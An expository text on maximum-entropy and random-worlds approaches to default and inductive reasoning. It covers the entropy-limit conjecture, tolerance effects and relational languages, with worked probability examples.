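We can read "birds typically fly" as the constraint that a bird flies with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is a small number that shrinks to zero. A cautious reasoner accepts a new default only if its conditional probability tends to 1 under every choice of probability functions that satisfies these constraints. This reasoner, like one who relies on strict entailment, cannot conclude whether red birds typically fly.

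According to Grove and colleagues, the remedy Goldszmidt, Morris and Pearl proposed in 1990 is to consider only the probability function with the greatest entropy for each ε. A default follows from the rules if its probability under these functions tends to 1 as ε tends to 0.

Suppose birds typically fly, penguins typically do not, and all penguins are birds. When ε is tiny, an atom's weight in the product form is a number close to 1 multiplied by a small factor for each default the atom breaks. Let u be the factor for a bird that does not fly and v the factor for a penguin that flies.

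| Kind of bird | Weight |
|---|---|
| other bird, flies | 1 |
| other bird, does not fly | u |
| penguin, flies | v |
| penguin, does not fly | u |

The penguin rule makes v about ε times u. The bird rule makes the total flightless weight, 2u, about ε, so u is about ε/2 and v about ε²/2. The two rules are compatible because penguins make up only about ε/2 of birds.

The method also answers questions that the rules leave open. A black penguin is as unlikely to fly as any other penguin, since no rule mentions colour. If we add that birds typically have wings, then penguins typically have them too, even though they are exceptional in not flying, because wings and flight are independent among birds.

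Bacchus and colleagues read the default "birds fly" as a statistical claim that almost all birds fly, within some tolerance. Grove and colleagues proved that a default follows in the system of Goldszmidt, Morris and Pearl exactly when counting worlds gives it a degree of belief of 1. This result requires all the defaults to share one tolerance, just as they share one ε in that system.

This proviso matters when rules conflict. Suppose Quakers are typically pacifists and Republicans typically are not, and Nixon is both. Solving for the factors gives odds that he is a pacifist equal to the Republican rule's tolerance divided by the Quaker rule's. With a shared tolerance, the probability is 1/2. If the tolerances can shrink at different rates, the probability can approach any value from 0 to 1, so counting gives no degree of belief.

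A shared tolerance can also produce odd results. Suppose web-footed birds typically swim and desert animals typically do not. The probability that a web-footed bird in the desert swims tends to 0.6. Now add that birds typically do not swim. The rule about web-footed birds should override this, and any effect the new rule still has should lower the probability. Instead, the limit rises to 0.75. The desert rule keeps swimmers rare by applying a small factor to their probability. When few birds swim, that factor can be twice as large, and it also applies to our bird. Neither limit is 1, so the default system draws no conclusion in either case, but the change would affect anyone who used the probabilities to make a decision.

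### When the exceptional class disappears

Penguins' share of birds shrinks to zero along with ε, which makes it hard to work directly with the limit. Grove and colleagues isolate the problem in a smaller knowledge base, in which almost no animals are penguins, almost no penguins fly, and Tweety is a penguin.

With a million animals and a tolerance of 1%, most worlds that fit the statements have close to 10,000 penguins, the most that the first statement allows. About 100 of those penguins fly, so Tweety's probability of flying is about 0.01, and it approaches 0 as the tolerance does. If we delete the rule about flying penguins, about 5,000 of the 10,000 fly and the probability is 0.5 at every tolerance.

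In the limit, the maximum-entropy function is the same with or without the rule. It gives probability 0 to flying penguins, 0 to flightless penguins and 1/2 to each of the other two atoms, so Tweety's probability of flying would be 0 divided by 0. The theorem that equates counting with maximum entropy excludes such cases, and Grove and colleagues acknowledge that this excludes most examples from default reasoning.

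We keep the information if we divide before letting the tolerance shrink, as Goldszmidt, Morris and Pearl did with ε. Grove and colleagues think this calculation is very hard in general. Direct inference, whose proof does not use entropy, avoids the difficulty and uses the statistic about penguins directly to give a probability of 0 that Tweety flies.

The same problem arises for questions about existence. "Nothing is a penguin" and "almost nothing is a penguin" lead to the same limiting function, but counting gives "there is a penguin" a degree of belief of 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. With 1,000 animals and a tolerance of 1%, there is only one way to have no penguins but more than 10²³ ways to have ten.

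### Two answers with the same entropy

Suppose we know that the share of a group with property p is either at most 0.3 or at least 0.7. The shares 0.3 and 0.7 then tie for the greatest entropy, as they do when they are the only permitted values.

Counting settles the tie at any fixed pair of tolerances, but the result depends on the pair. Suppose that in a group of 1,000, "at most 0.3" has a tolerance of 0.01 and "at least 0.7" has a tolerance of 0.02. The first then allows at most 310 members with p, and the second allows at least 680. Worlds with 680 or more such members outnumber worlds with 310 or fewer by more than 2,000 to 1, because 680 is nearer to an even split than 310. Exchanging the tolerances reverses the result, and equal tolerances give 0.5. As the tolerances shrink, the answer can therefore tend to 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, so the method assigns no degree of belief.

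A small change to the numbers removes the tie. Both methods give 0.6 if "at least 0.7" becomes "at least 0.6", and 0.3 if it becomes "at least 0.71". A Bayesian with a uniform prior over the possible shares gets 0.5 from the original statement, and a small change in a threshold changes that answer only slightly.

Tolerances can matter even when only one function has the greatest entropy. Suppose we know that either about 30% of the group have p and Carol is one of them, or about 30% have p and she is not one of them. The probability that Carol has p is 1 if the first "about" is looser than the second and 0 if it is tighter, because nearly all the worlds come from the looser alternative, though 0.3 seems the obvious answer. Even the question "do about 30% have p?" can lack an answer when the knowledge base contains that statistic, because the "about" in the question may be stricter than the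 one in the knowledge base.

### Statements about everyone or someone

The knowledge bases so far have mostly described kinds of individuals. To assign a degree of belief to "everyone has p", we need probabilities for whole populations.

Barnett and Paris (2008) proposed starting with n named individuals, reading "everyone" as "each of these n" and "someone" as "at least one of these n". Each atom is then a complete description of the population, or world. We find the probability function with the greatest entropy for each n and take the limit as n grows.

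If a reasoner's degree of belief that everyone has p is 0.7, the only description that makes this true gets probability 0.7, and the others share the remaining 0.3 equally.

| Number of individuals | Descriptions | Probability that Carol has p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.700 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.800 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.829 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.850 |

The limit is 0.85. Carol has p if everyone does, which contributes 0.7. Otherwise she has an even chance, which contributes half of 0.3, or 0.15. The basic form of random worlds cannot express this problem, because a degree of belief is not true in some worlds and false in others.

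Some statements are true only of infinite populations, so neither Barnett and Paris's method nor counting can be applied to them. An example is that every event has a later one, where "later" is transitive and no event is later than itself.

Williamson instead compares probability functions defined on the infinite population. Their total entropy is usually infinite, so one function counts as having greater entropy than another if its entropy over the first n individuals is greater for all sufficiently large n. Among the functions that fit the premises, the reasoner uses those that no other exceeds in entropy. If there are none, Williamson's convention is to conclude only what all the functions that fit the premises agree on. Landes, Rafiee Rad and Williamson (2022), in *Determining Maximal Entropy Functions for Objective Bayesian Inductive Logic*, work through the example of 0.7 and also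 get 0.85.

### Do the two extensions agree?

Williamson conjectured that they always agree where both apply. More exactly, if Barnett and Paris's limit exists and satisfies the premises, then it is the only function that no other function beats. If this is true, it would support the claim that maximum entropy picks out a single logic for uncertain reasoning about unlimited populations. Landes, Rafiee Rad and Williamson (2021), in *Towards the entropy-limit conjecture*, proved it for premises that use only "all". Together with earlier work, this gives the following picture for premises that the reasoner holds with certainty:

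| Form of the premise | Example | Status of the conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Properties only, no relations | Some birds do not fly | Proved |
| No "all" or "some" | Carol knows Dan | Proved |
| "Some" only | Someone knows Dan | Proved |
| "All" only | Nobody employs themselves | Proved |
| "Some", then "all" | Someone knows everyone | Open |
| "All", then "some" | Everyone knows someone | Open |

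The conjecture also holds for a single uncertain premise if it holds both for that premise and for its negation. This covers the 0.7 example, because "everyone has p" uses only "all" and its negation, "someone lacks p", uses only "some". The general question was still open when Williamson surveyed the field in 2023.

"Someone knows everyone" looked like a possible counterexample. Landes (2020), in *The Entropy-Limit (Conjecture) for Σ2-Premisses*, calculated the limit and found that it is the uniform function, as if there were no premise. In a population of 1,000, the probability that the person who knows everyone is among the first ten is only about 1%. As the population grows, that person is almost certainly outside any fixed group, and the probabilities within the group become uniform. But under the uniform function on an infinite population, the probability that somebody knows everyone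 is 0, although the reasoner was certain of it.

For this premise, no function is best under Williamson's comparison either. Roughly, one can always raise the entropy by making it likely that the person who knows everyone comes later in the list. Landes concludes that the limit does not properly exist here, so this premise is not a counterexample to the conjecture.

Random-worlds counting can handle this case. It assigns a degree of belief of 1 to "someone knows everyone" and 1/2 to "Carol knows Dan". No single probability function on an infinite population could combine these values with the corresponding ones for everyone else, but the random-worlds method describes only large finite populations, where the values are consistent.

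### Certainty from almost nothing

The two extensions can agree on an unreasonable answer. Suppose we learn that if anyone in a group has a rare infection, then Carol has it. With ten people, Carol has it in 512 of the possible descriptions, because each of the other nine may or may not have it, and nobody has it in the one remaining description. The probability that Carol is infected is therefore 512/513, and it tends to 1 as the group grows. Counting gives the same result. Most people would take the statement as a reason to test Carol first, not as near-proof that she is ill. As with jaundice, adding the true rate to the knowledge base would prevent the error.

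Without premises, the universal law "all ravens are black" gets probability 0, because the share of descriptions in which it holds shrinks to 0. Observing black ravens cannot raise this probability, since conditioning leaves a probability of 0 unchanged. Williamson reports more generally that every statement naming no individual has probability 0 or 1.

A different prior solves this. Suppose a reasoner gives probability 0.1 to the hypothesis that everything has p and otherwise treats all descriptions as equally likely. After ten individuals in a row turn out to have p, the probability of the universal hypothesis is

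0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9/1,024) = 0.991

*Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012) develops this approach for a much richer language. It combines minimum relative entropy with a non-dogmatic prior, which does not rule out hypotheses in advance. The reasoner can then learn general laws in the limit, but the prior's weights must be chosen by some criterion other than entropy.

### Relations between individuals

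When the language includes a two-place relation such as "x treats y", counting worlds no longer matches maximizing the entropy of a population's shares. If all we know is that only doctors treat people, the share of doctors could be anything, so maximizing entropy over the shares alone makes half of all people doctors.

Counting worlds gives a very different answer. Among n people, a doctor may treat any set of them, which allows 2ⁿ possibilities, while someone who is not a doctor treats nobody, which allows only one. The probability that a given person is a doctor is therefore 2ⁿ/(2ⁿ + 1), or 0.999 among ten people. Barnett and Paris's method gives the same figure, since it spreads probability evenly over complete descriptions. The same mechanism gave patients a 0.623 probability of jaundice, but there each patient had only one or two extra possibilities, whereas here a doctor's possibilities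 double with each new person. If we add that 1% of people are doctors, direct inference restores the sensible answer for someone about whom we know nothing else.

Relations, like properties, cause no problems if the knowledge base never mentions them. Grove and colleagues can even answer some questions about relations when the knowledge base mentions only properties. Problems arise when the knowledge base contains information about the relations themselves.

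Grove and colleagues doubt that any adjustment can save the connection between random worlds and maximum entropy once the language includes a two-place relation. If the language has only properties, a finite list of atoms describes everything that could be true of an individual, so the share of individuals in each atom summarises a population. With even one two-place relation, the list of possible descriptions is infinite, because an individual may have one neighbour, two neighbours, three, and so on. In almost all large populations, no two individuals satisfy the same descriptions, so each would need its own atom. They have no theorem that rules out a substitute for entropy, and say it is unclear how such a theorem would be stated.

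Random-worlds degrees of belief are provably uncomputable in general once the knowledge base mentions relations, even without statistics or any way to say that two individuals are identical. If the knowledge base has only properties and names, and no statistics, the degrees of belief exist and a program can calculate them. In a very rich language, every method faces this difficulty, including conditioning on a prior. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) proves that in a language able to express the arithmetic of whole numbers, no computable probability function satisfies the axioms that Gaifman and Snir proposed for statements with quantifiers.

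### Ways of keeping relations manageable

Williamson describes a large class of relational problems that a program can always solve. The program replaces each premise with the part that concerns named individuals. For example, "Carol knows someone" already has probability 1 under the uniform function, so it adds nothing. "Dan is insured or everyone is retired" with probability 0.9 becomes "Dan is insured" with probability 0.9, because "everyone is retired" has probability 0. The result is an ordinary maximum-entropy problem with a few propositions. The method does not cover a universal law such as "only doctors treat people", because the uniform function gives it probability 0 while the reasoner is sure of it.

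Jaeger's 1994 logic makes no default assumptions about statistics, allows relations and does not need a complete list of atoms. Its statistics describe the whole domain, and beliefs about a particular individual are as close to them in relative entropy as the reasoner's other information permits. The calculation only has to distinguish the cases that appear in this information. When the information gives a probability to each of several exclusive cases, the result is the same as Jeffrey's rule gives. The drawbacks are that the logic often answers with a range and that it does not allow "or" between constraints on beliefs, since the permitted set would then no longer be convex.

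A third approach applies maximum entropy to rules about relations among a fixed list of individuals. *Maximum Entropy Applied to Inductive Logic and Reasoning* summarises a logic by Beierle, Finthammer and Kern-Isberner that supports two readings of such rules. Suppose ten pairs of people are in contact, and the rule is that the first person in a pair infects the second with probability 0.3. The grounding reading applies the rule to every pair separately, while the aggregation reading fixes only the average. The two readings often coincide. For example, if nothing distinguishes the pairs, maximum entropy gives each of them 0.3 on both readings.

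The grounding and aggregation readings differ once we know more about one pair. If Eric infects Tom with probability 0.9, the grounding reading is contradictory unless the rule makes an exception for them. The aggregation reading lowers the other nine pairs to 0.233 to keep the average at 0.3, which is right if 0.3 summarises these ten pairs but wrong if it describes how infectious the disease is. Both readings also require the reasoner to decide which people to include. A single two-place relation among ten people already has 2¹⁰⁰ complete descriptions, and the answers can change with the number of people. For "only doctors treat people", the probability that a given person is a doctor is 0.667 in a population of one and 0.8 in a population of two.
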